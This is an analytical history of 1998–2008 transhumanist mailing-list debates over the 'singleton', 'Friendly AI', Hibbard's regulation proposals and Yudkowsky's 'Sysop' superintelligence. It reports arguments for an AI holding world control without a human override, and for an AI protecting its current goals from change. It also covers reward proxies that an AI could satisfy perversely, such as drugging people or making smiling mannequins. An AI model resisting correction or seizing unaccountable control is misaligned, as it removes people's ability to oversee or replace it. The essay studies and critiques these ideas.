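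Bostrom's argument in favour was about a singleton "of a good type". Whether anyone should try to create one depends on how likely it is to be good, compared with how likely a divided world is to ruin itself. Neither likelihood follows from the concept of a singleton or from his evidence that one is coming. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, but that trend would also fit a future with three or four large blocs. He also thought that AI and lie detection might help a singleton to form, while cryptography might make a strongly centralised one harder to establish.

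### One word for a parliament and a machine

The abstract term was useful because many people on the list rejected central control on principle, and "world government" would have brought that quarrel into discussions of the distant future. Bostrom's stated reasons for the word were analytical, but he also wanted to remove some of the older phrase's associations. He warned against assuming that a singleton must be rigid, unimaginative or inclined to micromanage, as large human bureaucracies often are. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life.

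Grouping a world parliament with a machine that rules the world is also useful for some purposes, because nobody can emigrate from either and neither has a neighbour to learn from. But voters can replace a parliament, while people ruled by a machine may have no way to replace it. Neither definition of "singleton" mentions consent, elections or how the singleton came about. "Takeover" draws attention to these things because it means gaining control without the consent of everyone else. A treaty could create a singleton without any takeover. Bostrom's examples also include an upload that achieves world domination, an outcome he had listed among the existential catastrophes in 2002.

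The breadth of the word "singleton" led to a disagreement on Overcoming Bias in 2008, in the same thread where Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about "total war". Yudkowsky had asked what would stop a sadist from torturing vast numbers of minds in a private star system. Russell Wallace, a commenter, thought no singleton was needed, because a hundred concerned neighbours could aim giant lasers at the torturer and demand that he stop. Carl Shulman replied that a broadly shared moral code, with provisions for spreading and defending it, was one of Bostrom's own examples of a singleton. Wallace answered that if the word was that broad, "then we are already in a singleton", and he didn't think anyone would object to keeping that feature of the world.

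Wallace had a fair point against Shulman's short version, but Bostrom's conditions are stricter. Bostrom requires a moral code to produce coordinated action by the whole of world society. Most people today condemn murder, but their governments still run arms races, so the present world is not a singleton.

Shulman and Wallace also disagreed about whether evolved competitors would protect strangers. Shulman doubted that they would give up resources to do so, since those who did would leave fewer descendants. Wallace replied that those who punished a torturer might recover what they spent by seizing some of his resources. He added that there might be too few generations for much evolution, because colonists starting from one star would need few doublings to occupy every star within reach. For 10²² stars, they would need about 73. But this is a minimum, because colonists who can only reach the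 next star cannot keep doubling their territory. If each generation travels 10 light years, crossing a billion light years takes 100 million generations. Wallace's argument therefore works only if the colonists travel very far at each step.

By then people had strong feelings about the word. A commenter named Chris wrote in the same thread that "any government with absolute power terrifies me absolutely", and preferred rival powers, even with many casualties, to any singleton he could think of. Yudkowsky found the future *without* a singleton "obviously abhorrent", though he counted a federated world government as one possible kind of singleton. Democratic control did not reassure Chris, because whoever wrote the first constitution might keep the power for himself. He objected to any power without rivals, whether it was a machine or a world parliament.

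The standard examples changed too. Bostrom's 2005 list began with a democratic world republic. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry last edited in 2020, keeps his definition almost unchanged and allows that a singleton could be good or bad. But its opening examples replace the democratic republic with an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion and a world government "armed with mind control and social surveillance technologies".

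## Did "Friendly AI" turn a political question into a design question?

Bostrom argued only for a good singleton and left open how anyone could make one good. He and Yudkowsky debated that question on the Extropians list in December 1998, nearly two years before Yudkowsky began writing about "Friendly AI".

Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew what was objectively right, so the best course was to create minds clever enough to find out. Bostrom replied that everyone on the list already knew some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He suggested that another might be that people alive today should have the chance to survive the Singularity. He thought it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that would dramatically improve their chance.

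Three hours later Yudkowsky answered that if human survival really mattered, superintelligences would work that out for themselves, and that if it did not, people should not impose their "moral guesses" on them. He feared that humanity would wipe itself out if the Singularity took too long, and he noted that 150,000 people were dying every day.

At that rate, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, a little under 1 per cent of the six billion people then alive. If we count only those people, the delay is worth it if it raises their chance of surviving the Singularity from, for example, 50 per cent to more than about 50.5 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent risk that humanity destroys itself during the year, the chance has to reach about 51 per cent. A dramatic improvement would easily exceed either threshold, so the disagreement was about whether waiting could bring one, and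 Yudkowsky thought waiting was far more likely to make things worse.

Three days later Bostrom (1998) suggested that people might protect themselves by defining a moral system that put great value on human survival and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky had objected that a careless definition of "human" might condemn people to endless lives that the machine would not let them change. Bostrom suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky thought it would be immoral even to make sure that superintelligences were kind to people. Bostrom said he would not vote for a policy of martyrdom, and that the universe had enough resources for superintelligences to be generous.

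Bostrom was therefore already treating the problem as one of design in 1998, but his design included a political institution through which people could change the rules after the machine was running.

### From "friendly" to "Friendly"

In September 2000 Yudkowsky was still using "friendly" in a sense close to its everyday one. In a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", he wrote that only a friend of the AI could build a friendly AI, because an adversarial attitude would affect how they built it. By November he was capitalizing the word. He admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the subject while he took an objective morality for granted, and said he could now describe Friendliness strictly in terms of cause and effect. In April 2001 he circulated a long draft for comment, and the Singularity Institute launched the finished version on 15 June.

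Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for AIs advanced enough to make plans in the real world. A Friendly AI would act in ways that benefited people and did not harm them. It did not need human feelings of friendship or a pleasant manner. His main concern was whether the AI would keep behaving this way after it had rewritten its own code many times and become far smarter than its makers. He assumed that by then nobody could restrain it by force.

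The AI therefore had to keep its goals as it changed but also be willing to correct them, two requirements that are in tension. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would keep its goals because a mind judges any change to itself by the goals it already has. He wrote that Gandhi could have decided to become evil, but he cared about people and would have seen that they would get hurt. Similarly, an AI that wanted to be Friendly would not want to delete that goal. Lesser aims such as curiosity would matter only to the extent that the AI predicted they would serve the main one.

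But an AI with slightly wrong goals would protect those just as faithfully. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its current idea of Friendliness as a set of guesses about something outside itself, never as a fixed definition, and treat what the programmers tell it as evidence. If a programmer types "Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that what she types can differ from what she means. Later it should apply the same lesson to its own origins. If it finds that a goal came from a programmer's prejudice or a mistake in the code, it should work out what it would have wanted without the error.

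He also described temporary safeguards, such as having a young AI count the improvements it had made since its programmers last checked on it. After 50,000 improvements it would call the programmers and stop trying to grow, and after 51,000 it would go into stasis until they came. He wanted the AI to understand and agree with such measures, because he thought an AI that no longer wanted to be Friendly would get around them.

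### What the capital letter did

The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives "Friendly AI" three meanings: a field of study, an AI that was designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is Friendly now. Because the second meaning depends only on the designers' intention, it would still cover an AI that had begun to kill people, a case Yudkowsky called a "failure of Friendliness". The technical term thus kept the favorable connotations of the ordinary word "friendly" even when it referred only to what the designers hoped for.

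"UnFriendly" departed from ordinary English in a more useful way. Yudkowsky discussed an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, that turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it. Such a machine would be unFriendly even though it bore nobody any ill will, and the odd spelling reminded readers that a disaster did not require hatred or rebellion.

Only the capital letter distinguished the technical term "Friendly" from the ordinary word, and people couldn't hear it in speech. In *Friendly artificial intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong's wiki, Nesov, Davis and wedrifid (2009) were still debating how to write the opposite. Davis wanted "unFriendly" throughout because it was a technical term, while Nesov found the "funny capitalization" a little too much. The theory behind the word was nearly as long as a book, but a newcomer who only heard that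 the institute was building "friendly AI" would probably have thought it a nice idea.

### Counting everyone without a vote

Yudkowsky illustrated how a Friendly AI might deal with politics by inventing a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there. He admitted that he had to invent the case because he could not think of an interesting issue that people had argued entirely in such terms. That is a large concession, because counting accidents would not settle who should bear a burden or who has the right to decide, which is what many political disputes are about.

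Yudkowsky's other answer to conflicts of values started by dividing the human mind into three layers. The first contains the complex features that practically all healthy people share, the second contains abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the third contains each person's own beliefs and ideas. He thought a mature AI should base its morality on the first two layers, taken across all of humanity, and leave out its programmers' personal opinions. He expected selfish wishes to cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours somebody different, and shared altruism to add up, like the light waves in a laser.

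If one child wants all of a chocolate bar and another wants to split it equally, three-quarters to one-quarter is not a fair compromise, according to Yudkowsky. If 95 per cent of humanity thinks an equal split is basically fair, he argued, the other 5 per cent should not shift the result by each demanding the entire solar system. He called this a "majority vote", but people would not actually vote. The AI would calculate the result from its model of what people have in common.

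Yudkowsky's scheme was still a political position, and an egalitarian one. It counted everybody and gave the programmers no special weight once the AI had matured. To the question of who he was to decide what Friendliness was, he answered "Absolutely nobody!" But Bostrom's 1998 clause would have let people outvote the machine, whereas under Yudkowsky's scheme their objections would matter only if the machine's own philosophy required it to consider them. Ordinary people also had no way to check whether the machine had counted everybody.

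### The case against asking Congress

*Creating Friendly AI* ends with a policy chapter in which Yudkowsky marked regulation and "relinquishment" (deciding not to develop the technology) with minus signs. He gave a plus to "selective support", which meant choosing a preferred technology and speeding up its development. One attraction of selective support was that it would bring some benefit immediately, whereas a law has no effect until it has enough political power behind it.

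He expected the most advanced projects to have the cleverest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right, so he thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He thought lawmakers would prefer rules that sounded unbreakable, like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and that these would fail on a mind that could rewrite itself. He also doubted that a court could verify Friendliness. He argued that requiring it by law would be like requiring programmers to write modular code, because somebody who didn't grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular.

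The argument about verification is strong, and it would apply however fast or slowly AI arrived. The argument about clever researchers is weaker, because Yudkowsky himself expected growing computing power to reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it Friendly. Eventually, people who did not understand the problem could build one, perhaps even by accident. He took this as a reason for Friendly projects to hurry, but it is just as much a reason to slow the other projects down.

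Yudkowsky rejected a ban on the technology because he thought it impossible. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written in 2000 that "we" must relinquish such technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He expected a ban to leave the work to those who ignored it, as he had with nanotechnology in 1999. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt the growth of computing power to first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons.

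### Hibbard's objection

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to the SL4 and AGI mailing lists. He accused the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) of ignoring politics. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, and that the owners of those computers would choose the AIs' values. Companies would want profit, and governments would want political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make them serve everyone.

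He connected this to the wording of the institute's guidelines, which relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" but left the programmers or the AI to define them. A wealthy organisation could therefore define them to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines. The definition built on shared human nature would not help much at the start, because an AI could apply it only after studying a great many people. Until then, the AI would learn from whatever values its programmers gave it.

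Yudkowsky conceded the next day that the theory was unfinished and agreed that this was alarming. But he rejected the political diagnosis, writing, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it a set that fairly represented humanity. Doing so would take such a deep understanding of morality that nobody who had it would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. Everyone else would fail, and the AI would destroy them along with the rest of the world, so he described fighting over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

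The first step shows only that a capable builder *could* choose fairly, and the second is a guess about character. Hibbard had already pointed out that researchers work for hire and sell their discoveries, and that governments sometimes seize research, as he said happened with cryptography in the 1970s. A brilliant and decent researcher might solve the problem and then lose control of the solution.

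Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposals, among them that AI morality was easy and that no AI would suddenly become much more capable. Hibbard denied having said most of this. He said he had never claimed that safe AI was easy, and he compared regulating it to regulating nuclear power, where government inspectors also have to judge difficult designs. He agreed that he and Yudkowsky had different models of AI. In his, an AI learned whatever behaviour best satisfied its built-in values, so the way to make it safe was to choose those values well. He proposed starting with simple measures of human happiness, and wrote that babies likewise begin by loving their mothers for warmth and milk, then build something richer from there.

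### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to describe, in enough detail to enforce, one regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no one calling for regulation had yet met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and could perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10¹⁵, must have "human happiness" as its only initial value. Experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

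Hibbard's limit was 25 times the speed of a large computing facility he gave as an example. In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could exceed it, apart from exempted uses that posed no danger of becoming intelligent. In a looser version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Powerful chips might detect when they were joined into a large cluster, and shut down if there was no certificate. Treaties and an international inspectorate would cover other countries. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement. He also listed developments that would defeat the plan, such as a program that reached human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit.

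Yudkowsky attacked the value that the rule would require. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it by drugging everybody or by replacing people with vast numbers of microscopic smiling mannequins, and that the AI would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

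The argument was still going in June 2006, when Yudkowsky used the story of an army neural network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs but learned to find cloudy days. In an exchange that Hibbard posted, Yudkowsky said a much bigger network with the same photographs would have made the same mistake, because nothing in them showed which distinction the army wanted. He argued that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiling person from a tiny model of a smile and still class both as happiness. He suggested that Hibbard say the AI would "classify" things as humans do, because "recognize" made the right answer sound like part of the data. Hibbard agreed that this wording was better but didn't accept the conclusion, because he thought an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn what they meant.

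Yudkowsky was right that no vote could solve the design problem. A parliament could unanimously require AIs to value happiness and still get the mannequins. Hibbard also soon changed his theory. By 2004 he wanted the AI to keep learning what happiness looked like instead of having the answer built in, so a 2003 law based on his earlier theory would have needed amending almost at once. But Yudkowsky's design held up no better. In the 2006 exchange he could not immediately think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics. The licences, chip controls and treaties in Hibbard's draft did not depend on either man's theory of values, but they got much less attention in the exchange than the mannequins did.

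### "Known bugs"

Yudkowsky's reply to the draft regulation also contained his most quoted remark on politics from this dispute, which Hibbard later put on his website. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy had "known bugs", which would kill people in a Singularity. He said that democracy conferred only the illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

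Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. On the page with his critique, Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". This reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always caused misery when they got power.

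He offered two messages as evidence. In one, Samantha Atkins, another SL4 subscriber, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so they did not deserve Hibbard's faith. Her message fits the charge well. In the other, about known bugs, Yudkowsky criticised legislators for overconfidence and didn't mention the public's intelligence. A person can believe that Congress would write a bad AI law without despising voters.

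Yudkowsky applied a harsher test to Congress than to AI researchers. He had told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them. By that standard, most AI researchers were as dangerous as Congress, and nobody had elected them. He also ended his message with a specific regulation, saying that he would ban Hibbard's design if he were in the habit of trying to pass regulations.

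### Was the quarrel really about speed?

In a message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel suggested that the main division was instead between people who thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. He thought Hibbard had in mind a gradual arrival of AI, in which regulation and careful peer review might help. Much of what the institute said was more relevant to a sudden leap. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find reassuring.

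Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He saw three possible policies: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it with regulation. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and that frightened voters would never accept unregulated AI once machines began to surprise them. But he conceded that regulation would be too late if the Singularity came too quickly for the public and government to react. Yudkowsky also made a concession, telling Hibbard that he might treat the matter as ordinary politics if AIs were not capable of rapid self-improvement and officials could understand the choices involved.

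Whatever anyone called the AI, a hard takeoff would have made it look pointless to rely on rules that governments adopt only after seeing a dangerous machine, and Hibbard did not expect serious public pressure before then. Rules made in advance don't have this problem. A one-day takeoff could follow ten years of companies building larger and larger computers, and a licensing law could operate throughout those years. Yudkowsky's own theory gave a reason to want such a law. He told Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people might use them to create an AI they did not understand. He objected to controlling computers on the grounds that the world would never manage it, which is a view about governments and not about takeoff speed.

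Yudkowsky's conclusion that there was nothing to fight over also needed the claim that an AI built to serve a narrow interest would not work. Speed alone could not support the conclusion, because if the first AI will soon be the only one that matters, its owner's intentions matter more than ever.

| | Builders can make an AI serve anyone they choose | Attempts to favour one group always fail |
|---|---|---|
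| Hard takeoff | The first builder could rule everyone, so politics must act beforehand | Technical skill decides almost everything |
| Soft takeoff | Regulate the builders' choice of values | Regulators mainly need to prevent accidents |

Yudkowsky argued from the top right of this table and Hibbard from the bottom left. Goertzel's explanation accounts for the difference between the rows but not the difference between the columns, which the word "Friendly" made harder to see. To be Friendly, an AI had to keep the goals its builders intended, and those builders had to intend the good of humanity. An AI that faithfully served one bank would meet only the first condition, and the only word for it in this vocabulary was "unFriendly", which also covered an AI that destroyed the world by mistake. Hibbard was worried about cases like the bank's. Yudkowsky argued that nobody would succeed in building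 such an AI, but a reader who had only the words "Friendly" and "unFriendly" could easily miss that his position needed that argument.

### A hundred million dollars

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) turned this preference for technical work into a general argument about strategy. The argument had already appeared in a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). Yudkowsky distinguishes "majoritarian" strategies, which need most of a large group, such as a legislature or an electorate, to act, from "local" strategies, which need only enough talent and money in one place.

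A majoritarian strategy, he wrote, means building a movement from nothing, making it a force in public policy and defeating its opponents. That takes years and depends partly on luck and on whether the public is ready to listen. History books make success look more likely than it is, because they concentrate on the movements that had some effect and pass over the many that had none. He advised people not to try unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and added that one life would not be enough. He thought that raising a hundred million dollars was also hard, but far easier than bringing about a global political change.

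He was probably right about that comparison, but raising the money is only the first step of the local strategy. The project must then solve Friendliness, and do it before somebody else builds an AI without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of raising the money is 50 per cent and each of the other two steps has a 20 per cent chance. The whole plan then has a 2 per cent chance of success. A political campaign with a 5 per cent chance of winning, for a law with a 40 per cent chance of working, would have the same chance. The two strategies could also help each other, since a law that slowed careless projects would give a careful one more time. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a campaign against AI would instead drive research into secrecy and into the hands of people who cared less about safety.

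A local strategy is easier partly because its supporters do not have to persuade the people it will affect. Hibbard had been complaining about this since 2003. When Yudkowsky replaced the old guidelines with a proposal called collective volition, Hibbard welcomed the removal of the undefined words but objected that the proposal still discounted politics before the Singularity (*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, 2005).

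## How did the "Sysop" come to be called an enlightened despot?

Hibbard mainly asked who would choose an AI's values. Other critics asked what an AI would do with its power even if its values were good. Yudkowsky's best-known early answer was the "Sysop", a superintelligence that would stop people from harming one another and otherwise leave them alone. He proposed it on the Extropians list in March 2000. By December 2001 he had given up on it, and he put much of the blame on the name.

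"Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who ran a shared computer or an online bulletin board. A sysop handed out accounts, limited what users could do and banned troublemakers. To programmers it was an everyday word for a useful and slightly dull job, although the job came with complete power over the system.

### An offer to den Otter

On 12 March, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that den Otter support the creation of a "Sysop Mind" instead of pursuing his plan for a simultaneous group upload. The Sysop Mind would let den Otter upload and improve himself as much as he liked, but not hurt anybody.

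Both men thought that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind. But Yudkowsky argued that if such minds did not all end up with the same ultimate goal, programmers could give one instructions that it would carry out "for lack of anything better to do". The Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than the "OtterMind", his name for the uploaded den Otter. It would also need either far stronger physical defences or, more probably, control over the OtterMind's access to the physical world.

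That access would go through a "Sysop API". An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that one program will accept from another. For example, a word processor saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which rejects it if the file belongs to another user. An upload who wanted to move some matter would likewise send a request to the Sysop, which would carry it out unless it harmed someone else. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a man who can do anything he wants with his own matter, but gets an "illegal operation" error when he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house.

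The next day den Otter replied that this was "certainly better than nothing", but that it was never a good idea to be completely at someone's mercy. The Sysop might have a flaw, he argued, or might decide that it had better things to do than babysit, and nobody could stop it. "Who monitors the Sysop?" he asked. He compared the plan to a government implanting a chip in everyone to monitor their behaviour and correct it whenever they meant harm. He thought most people on the list would be outraged by that, and he asked why greater intelligence should make the same arrangement acceptable. He would support a Sysop only temporarily and in a desperate situation. It could bring everyone up to roughly the same level and then shut itself down.

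Yudkowsky answered two hours later that people rightly distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible and have a terrible record. He thought an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided that the anxiety caused by planning one would do more harm than leaving it out. An override would have made whoever held it a potential dictator, but without one nobody could correct the Sysop if its makers had got something wrong.

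Yudkowsky also said that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be thousands or even millions of years to a mind that fast. If the Sysop settles its goals once, people have to survive only that one decision. But if it keeps rewriting itself and each rewrite carries a small risk, the danger accumulates. A one-in-a-million chance of a fatal change per subjective year comes to about 63 per cent over a million such years.

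The offer was also conditional. Yudkowsky still thought that an AI might discover an objective morality, and he meant the Sysop's instructions as a default in case it did not. If the AI had found a moral reason to withdraw den Otter's protection, he would have lost it. Yudkowsky would have accepted that outcome, and he told den Otter that they were "fundamentally and mortally opposed" on this point.

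### Thirty per cent, out of thin air

On 14 March Yudkowsky said he wanted all the major Extropians and their organisations to reach a consensus. He thought the question had one correct answer. He estimated that a Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working, and that without one, any given person had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving, even if uploading was available. He told everyone to forget their instincts and ask which number was bigger.

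Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". The other figure followed from symmetry. If a thousand people upload and fight until one wins, each has a one in a thousand chance.

Den Otter did not accept that they would have to fight until only one was left. He suggested mutually assured destruction, the principle that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other, and said it was no less stable than an evolving superintelligence. If *d* is the chance that deterrence holds and all thousand survive, each person's chance of survival is *d* + (1 − *d*)/1000, which is above 30 per cent when *d* is above about 30 per cent. The argument therefore depended on whether deterrence was more likely to work than a Sysop, which the two numbers could not show. Yudkowsky thought deterrence would fail because whoever struck first would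 win.

His better argument was that the uploads would want a Sysop anyway. He asked den Otter to choose between a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system and a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. The average amount of matter is the same in both cases, so anyone who gets less and less out of each extra planet should take the guaranteed share. To secure their shares, the uploads would need a peace treaty and somebody to enforce it. None of them would trust another human with that job, so they would build a machine to do it. Thomas Hobbes had argued similarly in 1651 that people who can all kill one another have good reason to submit to a sovereign. Critics of Hobbes have asked ever since who protects people from the sovereign.

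A subscriber called sayke described the plan as a theocracy and asked what would happen if sayke wanted to *be* the treaty. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see sayke's source code and probably wouldn't trust it if he could. "You're an agent, not a tool," he wrote. In the same message he had called the difference between a competing agent and a very powerful tool "essentially subjective". If that is true, calling the Sysop a tool is no reason to trust it. Knowledge of how the Sysop works could justify trust, but only its builders would have that knowledge.

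### Dictators people can leave

Programmers already used "benevolent dictator" as a half-affectionate title for people with this kind of power. In free software, it means a project leader, often the founder, who has the last word on what goes into the program. Linus Torvalds had this role for the Linux kernel and Guido van Rossum for the Python language. The title is meant partly as a joke and partly as a warning to its holder.

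The joke works because free software licences let anyone copy the code and start a rival project, which programmers call a "fork". A leader who ignores the contributors may lose them, and because the leader knows this, they rarely need to leave. Users of a bulletin board who disliked its sysop could likewise log off and dial another.

The computing titles "sysop" and "benevolent dictator" both sounded mild because the people under them could go elsewhere. The Sysop would have kept the operator's powers, but people could not have left, since there would be only one solar system and one set of controls. Yudkowsky wrote that there would be "One Power to enforce The Rules".

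### The card deck and the hell polis

By 2001 Yudkowsky had a fuller argument for a single Sysop. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people are uploads living in independent computer societies called "polises". Yudkowsky thought this arrangement had two problems. If every new AI can found its own polis, one of them will eventually be an aggressor. And if polises have perfect defences, one of them can torture trillions of minds and the others cannot stop it.

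The first problem is repeated risk. If each new AI has a 2 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one of the first hundred will be is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. But the argument holds only if the existing AIs cannot stop the newcomer, and a group of them might well police new arrivals together. The makers of a single Sysop take the risk only once, but everybody's future depends on the result, and Yudkowsky guessed in 2000 that the chance of a bad outcome could be as high as 70 per cent.

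The torture case is harder to answer, because anyone who wants independent societies that nobody can interfere with has to accept that some of them may be horrific. Yudkowsky's solution was to put one operating system underneath all of them. Communities could have their own "Sysop skins", but the underlying system would intervene if anyone tried to create and abuse a sentient being. Everyone alive could upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, or stay on Earth. A parent might have to give each new citizen a minimum amount of computing power, so that people couldn't fall into poverty by copying themselves.

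He insisted that the "Transition Guide", not the programmers, would choose this future. This was his name for a Friendly AI that had become much more capable than any group of humans. It would have to decide whether to acquire power and how to use it. He listed some common objections, including "No one entity can be trusted with power", and said that each was a factual claim. If one turned out to be true, a Friendly AI would see this and create many independent civilisations.

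This makes the Sysop a prediction instead of a plan, but some of the objections were moral. An AI might be able to check whether defences beat weapons, but it could not check in the same way whether imposing any single rule on everyone is unacceptable. Yudkowsky also left the decision about power to the AI that would receive it. That is reassuring only if the AI is already trustworthy, and the critics doubted that it would be.

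### August 2001: the enlightened despot

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute defended the idea in a list discussion that summer. He wrote that somebody has to control matter in the end, and that one Blight, the malevolent superintelligence of Vinge's novel, would be enough to wipe everybody out. He asked what the stable state could be "if not Sysop or total death", and invited other suggestions.

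On 3 August 2001 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied under the subject line "Sysops and enlightened despots". He wrote that the Sysop was essentially the old scheme of the enlightened despot in a new science-fiction setting. He said such schemes had a huge range of ethical problems, but he concentrated on a practical one, which was that a despot needs accurate information about what everybody wants and no human ruler can get it. He argued that an AI would have to handle about as much information as the rest of society put together, and would have to grow whenever any part of society became more complex. Society would then have to either stop growing or spend most of its resources on watching itself.

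Sandberg was already writing about benevolent despotism in March 1999, before Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop to den Otter, so the name "Sysop" cannot have given him the idea of a despot. Somebody else on the list had brought up benevolent despotism, and Sandberg was surprised to see it there because it was the opposite of self-organisation. He argued that the despot would need to be at least a superintelligence, and that a society able to produce one would probably contain other systems nearly as clever. He added that a ruler as complex as the whole of society would have trouble governing itself. This was close to More's old argument against central planners, but Sandberg had adapted it to a planner much cleverer than any human.

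Sandberg added that some threats might be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. A Sysop would have to either let some of these through or forbid them all, which would confine people to a small range of safe activities. It might even run into a fatal threat during its search and destroy people who would have survived if they had been allowed to spread out. Sandberg preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters would happen but people would develop ways to deal with them. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse, but thought simple solutions such as the Sysop, or Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies, had an unfair advantage because they were easy to state.

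Atkins answered point by point the same day. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He said the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex single being it protected, and could send out copies of itself as the population grew. It would learn how to handle each new thing once and then remember. It could test whether something was dangerous by simulating it.

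Sandberg's despot tries to govern well and so has to know what everyone wants, but Atkins's Sysop only has to notice when one person is about to harm another, which takes much less information. In a society of six billion equally complex minds, Sandberg's ruler would be as large as all six billion together, while Atkins's would need the intelligence of one, plus whatever its copies required. Atkins had the better argument on this point, and calling the Sysop a despot made the difference easy to overlook.

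His answer about undecidable threats was weaker. A simulation shows only what a program does during the time simulated, and the program may do something harmful later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. The Sysop could avoid much of this difficulty by checking each action as it happened instead of predicting it, but it might still miss a danger made up of many small steps that each looked harmless.

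Sandberg also warned that opponents could use the scenario to attack transhumanists as people who wanted "a computer to rule the world". Atkins told him that the institute had "pretty much wiped out" references to the scenario on its website months earlier, and that the "new meme" was "Transition Guide".

The new term, "Transition Guide", meant the AI that would decide what to do, while "Sysop" meant what Yudkowsky expected that AI to become. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had launched that June, still described both. The new term was more accurate in one way, because it did not assume that the AI would become a Sysop. It also sounded gentler. A guide helps travellers along a path they have chosen, and they can usually dismiss the guide, but nobody could dismiss an AI with the power to decide humanity's future.

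According to Sandberg, an article about "nanarchy" in *Extropy* had already raised much of this. Before anyone spoke of a Sysop, Extropians used that word for automatic law enforcement by tiny machines that no human controlled, and they usually credited it to the computer scientist Mark Miller. Sandberg gave no author or date for the article, and Atkins, who had not seen it, asked for a link. It may have been Dave Krieger's interview with Miller. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* lists the first part of that interview in the contents of a 1993 issue, but the subtitle mentions physics and identity, not nanarchy, so the identification is a guess.

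The two sides still had some contact after the dispute. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online with More and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, to debate the future of AI.

### December 2001: a search for a neutral name

On SL4, the writer Damien Broderick tried to find a better word than "Sysop". He joked about "Prefect", an anagram of "perfect", and suggested "Monitor", "Custodian", "Protector" and "Steward". He thought "Steward" was probably the least offensive, but still called the idea "rather offensive however it's parsed".

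Yudkowsky replied that people who disliked the idea would naturally pick names that reminded everyone of what they disliked. He thought a rational argument should start with "a morally neutral term" for the hypothesis. He thought "Protector" was the only one of Broderick's suggestions that might be usable, because it did not specify how or why the Sysop protected people. The others all implied political and moral authority over people.

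This was a fair account of how loaded terms work, but it also applied to "Sysop", which Yudkowsky had chosen himself. A system operator is a person with authority over users, so he was asking critics to drop human associations that came with his own term.

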